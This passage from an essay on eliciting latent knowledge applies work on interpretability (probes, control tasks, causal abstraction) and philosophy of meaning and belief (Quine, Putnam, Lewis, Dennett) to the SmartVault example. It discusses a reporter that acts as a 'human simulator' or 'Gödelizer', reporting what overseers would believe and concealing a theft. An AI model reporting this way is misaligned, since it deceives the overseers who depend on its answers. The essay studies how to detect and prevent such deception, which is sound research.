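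This rules out the contrived decoder but does not determine how complex a probe to allow. The simplest probes are linear, and the next simplest, second-degree probes, can multiply two numbers. The choice matters in practice. On a task about agreement between tokens (words or parts of words), Lee and Kondor's second-degree probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of accuracy. Whichever level of complexity ARC chose, a breaker could describe a predictor that masks the diamond's location with enough keys to hide it from every probe at that level.

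### Probes that learn the task themselves

Choosing the most powerful decoder available has the opposite problem, since a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this in probes that look for grammar in ELMo, another early language model. It assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

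| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the large one would have done nearly as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

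Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They see no difference between learning the task and extracting the information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels really isolate the probe's contribution. Its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, though other tests had suggested the opposite.

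Control tasks remain in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to check that probes on reasoning models respond to more than a state's position in the chain of reasoning. They are a sensible way to avoid attributing to a network what its probe has learned. But a researcher still has to choose how much selectivity to trade for accuracy, and the network doesn't determine that choice.

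### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by intervening on the network instead of just reading it. If a state represents the diamond's location, changing that state should change the forecast the way moving the diamond would.

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a named intermediate variable. The researcher also proposes an alignment map, which rewrites the network's internal state in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher then takes the values of those coordinates from a run on one input, inserts them into a run on another, maps the result back into the network, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The success rate is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

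Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, the test is trivial. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, provided that:

- there are only countably many possible inputs, as there are with text
- different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output
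- the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit its layers in order
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the second condition lets the map recover the input from the internal state. The third lets it find a state that gives whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even without the last condition. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by the unfinished sentence "Kristi gave it to", and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy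 on untrained models with random weights. In a second task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both non-matching, they reached over 80% on small random networks.

A sceptic can argue from this result that if a powerful enough map can find the order of the names in a random network, it might also find "the diamond is gone" in a predictor that has never worked this out.

However, the theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it. For one algorithm in the second task, accuracy stayed around 50%. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training. The accuracy of linear maps reflected the 410-million-parameter model's real ability much better, roughly following it as the model trained. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but said they could not justify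 the intuition formally.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Icard, replies to them and links the theorem to an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition under which every suitable network does implement every algorithm, but they deny that every such mapping is explanatory. Suppose a child who sees two shapes and two faces can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, we would expect the same skill with pairs of arrows. A mapping helps to predict this only if the variables it identifies, here the judgments about each pair, exist in a form native to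 how the system works. Mappings as contrived as those in the theorem give no reason to expect that.

This reply rules out many of the absurd decoders. But Geiger and colleagues end up close to the sceptic's original position, because they expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the task, and they tie claims about representation to what the person explaining wants to predict.

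*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a match between a network and an algorithm still holds when we re-express the network's variables in an equivalent form. A match alone therefore does not show which part of the network holds the concept.

### The network's own computation as the decoder

The best reply to the observer claim is that a network's later layers are a non-arbitrary decoder. They already read the earlier layers, so we can say that the network knows whatever its later computation extracts and uses. ARC's criterion that a feature must help cause the model's low loss also ties knowledge to what the model uses.

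In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with exactly the structure of an attention head, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its own grammatical structure. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT's vectors, while a more restricted probe of an earlier type extracted 23.

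But this shows only what an attention head *could* extract. None of BERT's actual heads, with their trained weights, produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure. The information might be spread over several heads, or BERT might not use it. To find out what a network does use, we have to hold its weights fixed as well as its architecture.

With the weights fixed, the reply settles whether the network knows the masked bit *Z*. The network knows *Z* if its later layers combine *A* and *B* to recover *Z* and rely on the result. If they never combine *A* and *B*, the network doesn't know *Z*, even if an outside probe could easily recover it. The camera feed knows nothing because it has no later computation, and contrived alignment maps are excluded because the network does not contain them.

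For a network to use a fact, its later layers must use the internal state as information about that fact, and a change in the output when the fact changes doesn't show that they do. Suppose the later layers read only *A* and copy it to the output. If a researcher changes *Z* while holding *K* fixed, *A* changes and so does the output, so the network passes a simple causal test for using *Z*. Yet the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the diamond is there. Geiger and colleagues include use as information among their conditions for representation, along with the possibility of getting the fact wrong. Even when both conditions are met, more than one content may fit the same use.

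A network may also use a fact on some inputs and not on others. Suppose the predictor works out that a thief will take the diamond at midnight, and has to forecast a video that ends before dawn with the lights off. The screen will be black wherever the diamond is, so the theft doesn't affect the forecast. If the video ran until morning, the forecast would depend on the internal feature that represents the theft. It would be odd to say that the predictor knows about the theft only when the video is long enough. We can avoid this by asking whether the later layers use the feature across a range of inputs, but then someone has to choose the range. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) suggests that this choice matters for real models. Its method sorts inputs by how the network responds to interventions, and finds subsets on which a proposed algorithm fits almost perfectly, even if it fits less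 well overall.

The other gap is more serious for eliciting latent knowledge, because a predictor may use everything that makes a human statement true without using the human concept. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to add up probabilities over histories of the grid to find the objects that people ask about. The predictor may never compute this sum, because it can forecast well from the cells alone. If it knows only what its own later layers extract, it then knows nothing about the objects, even though this is the example where it is clearest what the direct translator should answer.

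Greater capability could make this more common. Finzi and colleagues also point out that in the Game of Life, an observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, while a limited one does better to learn about the objects the cells form. Human concepts may be partly shortcuts of this kind, and a predictor that needs fewer shortcuts might be less likely to use the same ones.

We can count such a predictor as knowing about the objects only if we allow some translation that it does not perform itself, so we have to choose which translations are simple enough. One practical way to choose is by the compute available to the reporter. ARC wants the modified model to take about as much compute to run as the original, so *V* could be the family of decoders that fit within that limit. The predictor's contribution would then be *I_V(h(X) → Z)* − *I_V(X → Z)*, the usable information it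 adds to what the same decoders could get from the raw input.

This quantity is exact once the budget is fixed, but it depends on the overseers' resources as well as on the predictor. It also assumes the best decoder in the family, judged against the true values of *Z*, which overseers don't have for thefts that nobody can detect. A budget large enough for the direct translator may well be large enough for the human simulator too.

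## Many interpretations of the same network that fit equally well

Even if we agree that a predictor's later layers use a particular internal feature, and agree on how to read that feature, we still have to say what it means. If it is active whenever the diamond is in the vault, it might represent the diamond, the diamond's image on camera, or the absence of thieves. Some philosophers argue that all the facts about how people use a sign can leave its meaning open, because several interpretations fit those facts equally well. If the same is true of a network's internal states, a reporter could translate them in more than one way, and nothing would make one of those translations the right one.

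### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. If the speaker agrees in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", then "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match as whole sentences.

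Even so, the word "gavagai" might refer to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or to attached rabbit parts, rather than to rabbits. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after deciding which local phrase means "the same". If the linguist translates that phrase as "stages of the same animal" instead, the speaker's answers fit rabbit stages just as well.

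Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other. Two manuals might even translate the same sentence into English sentences with opposite truth values, as long as no experience would prompt speakers to accept either. Quine thought more evidence couldn't settle which manual is right, because there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about".

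For ELK, the conflict over whole sentences matters much more than the conflict over words. If a reporter says there is a diamond on the pedestal, the owner doesn't care whether the predictor's concept is of diamonds or of diamond stages. But Quine's example supports only the conflict over words. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) describes it as a case where the choice between rabbits and their stages or parts makes no significant difference to which sentences count as true. Quine gave no worked example of two complete manuals that disagree about truth, and explained that writing a second manual for a known language would mean redoing the whole translation.

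Quine also deliberately ignored the speaker's brain, because he was interested in the usage that a community shares. ELK is about one particular predictor, so researchers can use its weights and activations as evidence. Quine accepted that a bilingual person's nerves might pair each sentence with its translation, but replied that another bilingual could have conflicting pairings and still speak both languages in the same way. That reply seems weak if we only want to know about the first bilingual. But a predictor that turns footage into forecasts may contain no English to pair anything with. The reporter would then introduce the pairing, and training might produce any of several.

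### Permuting the vault

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam used mathematical logic to make a related argument. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each predicate, and a set of ordered pairs to a relation such as "points at".

An example world has three objects: a diamond, a fake and a camera. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, and the camera points at the diamond. The fake is in a thief's bag. The diamond and the fake both sparkle. The permuted reading below replaces the diamond with the fake, the fake with the camera, and the camera with the diamond, wherever they occur.

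| Expression | Intended reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the fake |
| "the fake" | the fake | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | the diamond, the camera | the fake, the diamond |
| "sparkles" | the diamond, the fake | the fake, the camera |
| "points at" | camera → diamond | diamond → fake |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true on both readings. On the permuted reading, "the diamond" names the fake, and "is in the vault" applies to the fake. In "The camera points at the diamond", "the camera" now names the real diamond and "the diamond" names the fake, and "points at" now applies to that pair. "The fake is not in the vault" and "Something in the vault sparkles" also stay true. Every other sentence in this vocabulary keeps its truth value too, because the same permutation changes both what the names refer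 to and what the predicates apply to.

The permuted reading also gives sentences the correct truth values when the world changes. Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for the fake. The fake and the camera are now in the vault, so the permuted "is in the vault" applies to the camera and the diamond. "The diamond" still names the fake, so "The diamond is in the vault" is false on the permuted reading, as it should be. A reporter that somehow used this reading would warn the owner about the theft. Permutations of this kind are therefore not a problem for ELK, even though they are strange accounts of what the words refer to.

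An interpretation chosen to fit someone's opinions is more dangerous. After the theft, the owner looks at the screen and believes that the diamond is in the vault, that the fake is not, and that the camera points at the diamond. All three beliefs are false. But if "the diamond" names the fake and "the fake" names the diamond, and every other word keeps its meaning, the sentences that express those beliefs are all true.

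Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, states the general principle behind this as "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory". The exceptions are theories that contradict themselves and worlds with too few things in them. Putnam inferred that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might be false. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something other than our wish to be right must help determine what our words refer to.

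### Making the teacher's answers true

*For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research) by a writer with the username ctrout, applies this reasoning to the reporter. It treats the human teacher's answers as a set of sentences, and the predictor's network as the things those sentences might be about. The reporter then needs a dictionary that maps words to parts of the network, and training rewards a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. Someone learning a foreign language can be corrected by its speakers, but the reporter gets no corrections from the predictor when its dictionary is wrong.

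More training examples will probably rule out some bad dictionaries, such as one that maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. ctrout is more worried about a reporter that first predicts what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network on which that answer is true. Such an interpretation always exists in principle if the answers are consistent and the network is large enough, because the proof of Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows how to construct an interpretation that satisfies any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language. ctrout calls such reporters "Gödelizers". A Gödelizer always accurately reports what the network represents under its chosen interpretation, but it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

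Requiring one fixed dictionary for all inputs stops the reporter from making up a new one each time, but it does not by itself rule out the human simulator. The direct translator's answer, *T(z)*, and the human simulator's answer, *H(v(z))*, are both fixed functions of the predictor's state *z*. If a dictionary can link a sentence to any property of that state, it can link "the diamond is in the vault" to whether the state contains a forecast that would convince a human that the diamond is there. The human simulator translates accurately under that dictionary, so any objection to it has to explain why the dictionary is wrong.

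ctrout calls the task of finding the right dictionary "blind translation". The translator has all the words and all the things they might stand for, but no examples of correct pairings, much like scholars of Egyptian hieroglyphs before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. It would not help to train the reporter to be right about the world. That would amount to automating science, and wherever the predictor was mistaken, the reporter would hide what the predictor thought.

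The post itself proposes training the reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute. The reporter would answer questions about particular pieces of the predictor, small and large, and would be scored on how well its answers match what an expert says after a full investigation. This would at least make the reporter take the predictor's structure into account, but it would also copy any systematic mistakes the experts make.

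Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty for interpretability in general, which is how the experts themselves decide which interpretation is correct. In the hardest cases, a familiar concept such as "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself, so a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that evaluators are looking for. Evaluators could check whether interpretations of different parts fit together and judge which interpretation seems least invented. But anyone who could fully define those checks could train a reporter on them directly, and so would already have a plausible solution to ELK.

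### When the concepts do not line up

The examples so far assume that there is no ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and the human divide the world into the same objects. But people might think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while the predictor represents atoms. Or the predictor might forecast events using principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the predictor's model of the world is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people have no good words for it.

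They have no precise account of how to link the predictor's concepts to the human's, but they offer an intuition. The predictor's model and the human's model both forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way. A direct translator should join these two correspondences, going from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the human's model.

This helpful picture assumes that each model has one correct correspondence with reality. Quine's and Putnam's arguments challenge that assumption. If two correspondences explain the predictor's success equally well, there are two ways to complete the translation. Both translations give the same answers if they differ only as rabbits differ from rabbit stages, but they could give different answers in an ontology mismatch.

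A human concept might also cover two things that the predictor represents separately. ctrout imagines a vault in 1763 that holds a lump of jade. A century later, scientists found that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the lump is jadeite, and that this is what would matter to its owners if they understood the difference. The predictor predicts that some process will turn it into nephrite. If the owners ask whether the jade is still in the vault, "yes" seems to be a correct translation of the prediction, but it doesn't tell them that the jadeite has become nephrite.

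A better reporter would answer yes and add that the answer leaves out something the owners cannot yet understand. To do this, it would consider how people might refine their concept and check whether the answer depends on the refinement. It should not adopt a refined concept without telling anyone, because its answers would then look like ordinary English but mean something else.

Narrow elicitation covers only questions with an unambiguous answer. The jade case is awkward for it because the question seemed unambiguous in 1763. People can rule out the ambiguities they know about, but a more advanced predictor may draw distinctions that reveal more. Lewis accepts that some words refer equally to two things and, following the philosopher Hartry Field, gives Newton's "mass" as an example. He calls this moderate indeterminacy, since the rival interpretations have much in common. It doesn't affect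 most statements about mass or jade, but it may affect the ones that matter to the vault's owners.

### Whether the simplest interpretation is the right one

The most obvious reply is to choose the simplest interpretation. In English, the permuted "is in the vault" means something like "is the fake, while the diamond is in the vault; or is the camera, while the fake is in the vault; or is the diamond, while the camera is in the vault". Any sensible preference for short dictionaries would rule this out. Quine noted that linguists have similar preferences, such as translating a short word as "rabbit" and a longer one as "rabbit part". He thought this was reasonable as long as nobody mistakes it for a law about how speakers behave.

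Codebreaking shows why simplicity can be good evidence for an interpretation. If a short key turns a long message into sensible English, the key is almost certainly right, because there are too few short keys for one to do this by luck. But if the key can be as long as the message, you can find one that turns the message into any text of the same length. Similarly, a short dictionary that makes sense of a large predictor would be good evidence for its interpretation, but a dictionary as complicated as the predictor could be written to give almost any interpretation.

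The right dictionary between human concepts and the predictor's may be long. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor is. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, which could take more and more work as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to give the number of people in a room when the predictor represents the room as molecules, then atoms, then fields. With enough layers in between, the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but other mismatches might have the same effect.

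A preference for simplicity therefore rules out the harmless permuted interpretations but may favour the harmful human simulator. The example also suggests that we judge whether an interpretation is correct by some standard other than simplicity, since we still regard the direct translator as the right reporter when it is the more complicated one.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing reporters for computation. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator has to make its own inferences from the evidence. This advantage could increase as the predictor grows, but only if the training questions are hard enough that human-style inference requires a lot of computation. Even then, the penalty would help training find the direct translator but wouldn't explain why its interpretation is correct.

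### Whether causal history fixes meaning

Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on its history, so the way we use it now may not be enough to determine this. For example, astronomers named a planet "Neptune" in 1846, and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. ctrout points out that a model of the solar system without labels could be mistaken for a model of an atom.

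The post therefore suggests tracking each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears. If developers are about to train the predictor to recognize cats, they can look for a new cat-recognizing circuit. The reporter would see earlier states of each part of the network, the interpretations it gave them at the time, and the relevant training data. Developers might then understand the whole predictor while it was still simple, and update that understanding as it grew. This could fail if the predictor's concepts changed abruptly, as scientific theories sometimes do.

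A network's training history can help rule out interpretations. A circuit that formed in response to cats probably doesn't represent planets. The history is less helpful when possible causes always occur together. Whatever a diamond caused, its parts and its stages in time also caused, as with Quine's rabbits. More seriously, if every diamond in the predictor's early training appeared on a working camera, the diamond and its image both contributed to the feature that developed. Examples of camera tampering could separate the two, but developers could recognize only the tampering they understood.

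Putnam objected that any such constraint is, in Lewis's phrase, "just more theory". If we say that "cat" refers to whatever causes our use of the word, we have only added a sentence to our theory, and someone can reinterpret "causes" to make that sentence true as well. Lewis replied that the constraint requires words to stand in the actual causal relation to what they refer to, not just that our statement about causes be true under some interpretation.

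The same distinction arises in training. Suppose the teacher adds the answer "By 'diamond' I mean the real thing, not its image" to the training data. A reporter with a perverse dictionary can make this true by reinterpreting "real" and "image". Researchers could instead constrain the dictionary itself by changing part of the predictor's internal state and rewarding the reporter only when its answer changes in the right way. They would still need to know how the answer should change.

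### Whether some meanings are more natural

Lewis relied less on causes than on his proposal that some things and classes are better candidates for meaning than others, because they correspond to real similarities in nature. Pieces of gold form such a class. An object made up of the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and someone's left shoe is a much poorer candidate, though we can refer to it if we try. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. The correct interpretation is the one that best combines natural meanings with making what people say true. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, named this position "anti-nominalism", since it holds that classes are real and divide objectively into natural and arbitrary ones.

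This reply gives better results for the vault than a simple preference for short dictionaries. A diamond is carbon with a particular crystal structure, so it has a fairly short physical definition. "What a human would conclude from this video" would need an enormous one because it depends on human psychology. So even if the human simulator is the shorter program, its dictionary gives the word "diamond" a much less natural meaning.

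The advantage is smaller for other questions an owner might ask. Whether someone has stolen the diamond depends on who owns it, and ownership is a concept far removed from physics. Lewis also acknowledged that the trade-off between naturalness and truth is vague, and he expected some indeterminacy to remain. In a footnote, he allowed that rabbit stages might be no less natural than rabbits. This does little harm to the interpretation of whole sentences, and Daniel Dennett, who treats attributing beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour, is even more willing than Lewis to accept such ties between interpretations.

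If Lewis is right about what fixes meaning, his proposal answers the sceptic's doubt that a correct interpretation exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to find it. Nobody knows how to compute the length of a definition of "diamond" in fundamental physics, let alone train a reporter to minimize it.

### Whether ELK needs shared concepts

A bolder claim is that ELK is unsolvable unless people and the predictor share natural abstractions, meaning concepts that are simple and useful for both. The argument runs as follows:

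1. ELK allows the predictor to be as complicated and alien as we like.
2. It also assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond, and that this knowledge helps it to make forecasts.
3. So "diamond" must be a natural abstraction for the predictor as well as for people.
4. If it were not, people might see no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. They could then define the direct translator only if they already had all the predictor's knowledge.
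5. So ELK is solvable only for predictors whose concepts overlap with ours.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. In the Game of Life example, the predictor models only cells, yet it is clear how the direct translator should answer questions about objects. A defender could reply that the concept of an object would be useful to the predictor, even if the predictor never uses it. That saves the argument, but the shared abstraction is then a fact about the world that the predictor and the human both model, and need not be part of the predictor's computation.

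Some versions of the claim also require the concept to be useful to both for roughly the same reasons. Two people might track a ship, one by radar and the other from port schedules. They have different uses for its position, but each can understand the other's reports. Problems arise only when their methods disagree, such as when the ship secretly changes course. A translator that had learned to equate "the ship is in Rotterdam" with "the schedule puts the ship in Rotterdam" would then be wrong, just as a human simulator is wrong after someone tampers with the camera.

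People may also be able to recognize more than the fourth step assumes. Christiano and colleagues compare us to people who live in a simulation and receive its code from the aliens running it. These people might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules for themselves. With the code and a way to watch themselves on video, they might find the link between the program and ordinary life much sooner, and it could be obvious once they had found it. But Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with this hope, because they want to describe how people would recognize the right link for any predictor. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't address whether people could recognize the link, because it assumes that the human and the agent already share variables.

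Shared concepts would not be enough either. A predictor that models people may have a natural concept of the diamond being there and another of a human believing that it is there. If nobody is ever fooled in the training data, the two concepts match the teacher's answers equally well. Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers who found a neuron for one of these concepts might identify which one from the neuron's connections, since a neuron for human belief, for example, should depend on what the human can see. This test is promising if the predictor keeps the two concepts in separate, recognizable places, but a worst-case predictor might not.

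## Belief attribution as a predictive stance or a useful fiction

A predictor might behave as if it knew where the diamond was, even if no recognizable part of its network represented the diamond. Some philosophers think a belief is a pattern in a system's behaviour, so it need not be a part anyone could find inside the system. Others conclude that beliefs are useful fictions, or that they don't exist.

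### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

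In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can predict everything from physics alone. They watch a woman take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and hear her ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by calculating the movements of a vast number of particles, and finds the human's success miraculous. The car would have arrived whichever route the husband took, though different routes would involve different physical sequences. The Martian misses what these sequences have in common, which talk of the husband's beliefs and desires captures.

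Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts behaviour. He counts as a true believer any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively. His position draws on both the view that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, and the view that it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends on what we are interested in.

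Treating belief attribution as a predictive stance seems to give beliefs to too many things. We could say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and believes that it is colder. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* therefore requires belief attributions to unite behaviours that no lower-level explanation unites. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, with no shared chemistry that distinguishes these from the rest of its behaviour. A thermostat doesn't meet the requirement because a single mechanism explains everything it does. The SmartVault's predictor might meet it, even though it only produces forecasts. After a theft, it might forecast an empty pedestal, a guard running for the alarm or a visit from the insurers, and the diamond's absence unites these forecasts.

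### Patterns with noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a simple example to explain how a pattern can be real without being a separate object. He used one program to print six frames of 900 dots each. For each frame, the program printed ten rows in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, making five black squares. It then added a different amount of random noise to most of the frames.

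Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might describe the squares and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If noise reverses each dot with probability *p*, an efficient code needs about 900 × *H(p)* bits to list the exceptions, where *H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The squares themselves take only a few more. For Dennett's noise levels, this gives:

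| Noise | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 25% noise the squares are still a real pattern, although a quarter of the dots are wrong. At 50% noise the description is no shorter than a list of every dot. Dennett is reluctant to say that this frame contains a hidden pattern, even though the same program printed it.

People can have a belief even if they sometimes act against it, as long as attributing it to them makes their behaviour much easier to predict. Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life. To calculate its next move from the rules for cells, you would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but anyone who treats it as a chess player can make a good guess in their head. He also points out that people can win money by betting on such patterns, whereas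 astrologers can make money from the patterns they claim to see only by selling them to others.

### When two patterns fit the same behaviour

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both get rich by betting on their predictions. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones can calculate faster and place more bets.

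Dennett then supposes that Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can learn from their own errors how to improve their account. In that case, Dennett says, "no deeper fact of the matter" could establish that only one of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

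The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's claim is more radical, because his rival interpretations can make different predictions, whereas converting between temperature scales never changes a prediction. His claim also differs from Quine's about translation manuals, because Quine's rival manuals all fit the evidence perfectly, while Dennett's interpretations each fail to fit it in different places.

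A version of this could arise in the vault. Suppose one researcher thinks the predictor keeps track of the diamond, and another thinks it keeps track of what the guards believe about the diamond. Each researcher correctly anticipates 950 of the predictor's last 1,000 forecasts and dismisses the other 50 as noise, but they miss different forecasts. After a theft the guards haven't noticed, the researchers disagree about whether the predictor knows the diamond is gone. If this is a case like Ella's, no fact settles which of them is right.

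The obvious way to choose between the interpretations is to look inside the brain or network. Dennett concedes that a close enough look at Ella's brain just before she acted would favour one prediction. He replies that this would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and that one success doesn't show that an interpretation is better overall. His reply is reasonable if we want to predict someone's behaviour over many years with little effort, but it is less convincing for eliciting latent knowledge, because the vault's owner cares about one crucial case and would gladly accept the extra work. If the network's internals show that the forecast depends on the real diamond, it doesn't matter that the other interpretation has an equally good record. Dennett's conclusion would apply here only if the internals were ambiguous too.

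### Four views of the same sentence

People often confuse several views about what makes it acceptable to attribute beliefs. For example, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a strategy "without any metaphysical implication". That is true of the stance as a way of making predictions, since we can use it on a thermostat without making any metaphysical commitment. But Dennett also holds that when the stance works well enough, we have found a real pattern.

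He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett calls his own position "mild realism", and leaves it to others to decide whether it is a form of realism or of instrumentalism. It helps to separate four views:

- **Mild realism.** Belief talk is true when it describes a real pattern, even if no single part of the system corresponds to the belief.
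- **Instrumentalism.** Belief talk is a tool for making predictions. We should ask whether it works, not whether it is true.
- **Fictionalism.** Belief talk makes claims that are literally untrue, or that speakers don't seriously commit themselves to, but it is useful to talk as if they were true.
- **Eliminativism.** Belief talk belongs to a mistaken theory, and we should replace it with a better one when we can.

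They give different accounts of the sentence "The predictor knows the diamond is gone", and of what a good reporter would do.

| View | Status of the sentence | What the reporter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mild realism | True if it describes a real pattern | Report what the pattern supports |
| Instrumentalism | A tool that works well or badly | Give answers that help the owner predict and act |
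| Fictionalism | Untrue, but perhaps correct within a useful story | Answer as the rules of the story require |
| Eliminativism | False | Describe the network's state in better terms |

All four allow that there may be something worth telling the owner. Even an eliminativist can say that the network is in a state that normally occurs only after thefts, and that this state influences the forecast.

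### An argument that some networks have no beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people have no beliefs. They illustrated this with a small network that had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The argument goes roughly like this:

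1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states. A person can gain or lose one while keeping most of the others, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it.
2. Common sense also assumes that everyone who believes that dogs have fur has something in common, which helps explain what they do.
3. No separate part of the first network stores "Dogs have fur". The same weights help to produce its answers to many sentences, so it makes little sense to ask which stored sentence caused a particular answer.
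4. The second network stores the sentence too, but its weights are different throughout. The two networks share no natural feature, at the level of units and weights, that amounts to storing it.
5. So if people store information in this way, they have no states of the kind that common sense describes.
6. If a theory is this badly wrong about the things it describes, they don't exist. So people would have no beliefs.

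To see why the first step matters, suppose Alice goes to her office. She believes she can send email from there and that her assistant is there, and either belief would give her a reason to go. We ordinarily think that only one of these beliefs might have led her to go, and that there is a fact about which one did. If both beliefs are spread across the same weights, it is hard to see what that fact could be.

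The conclusion is conditional. Stich later described the argument as being about "certain sorts of connectionist models", meaning certain kinds of neural network. If a predictor is of that sort, the argument implies that "The predictor knows the diamond is gone" is false, however well the predictor forecasts.

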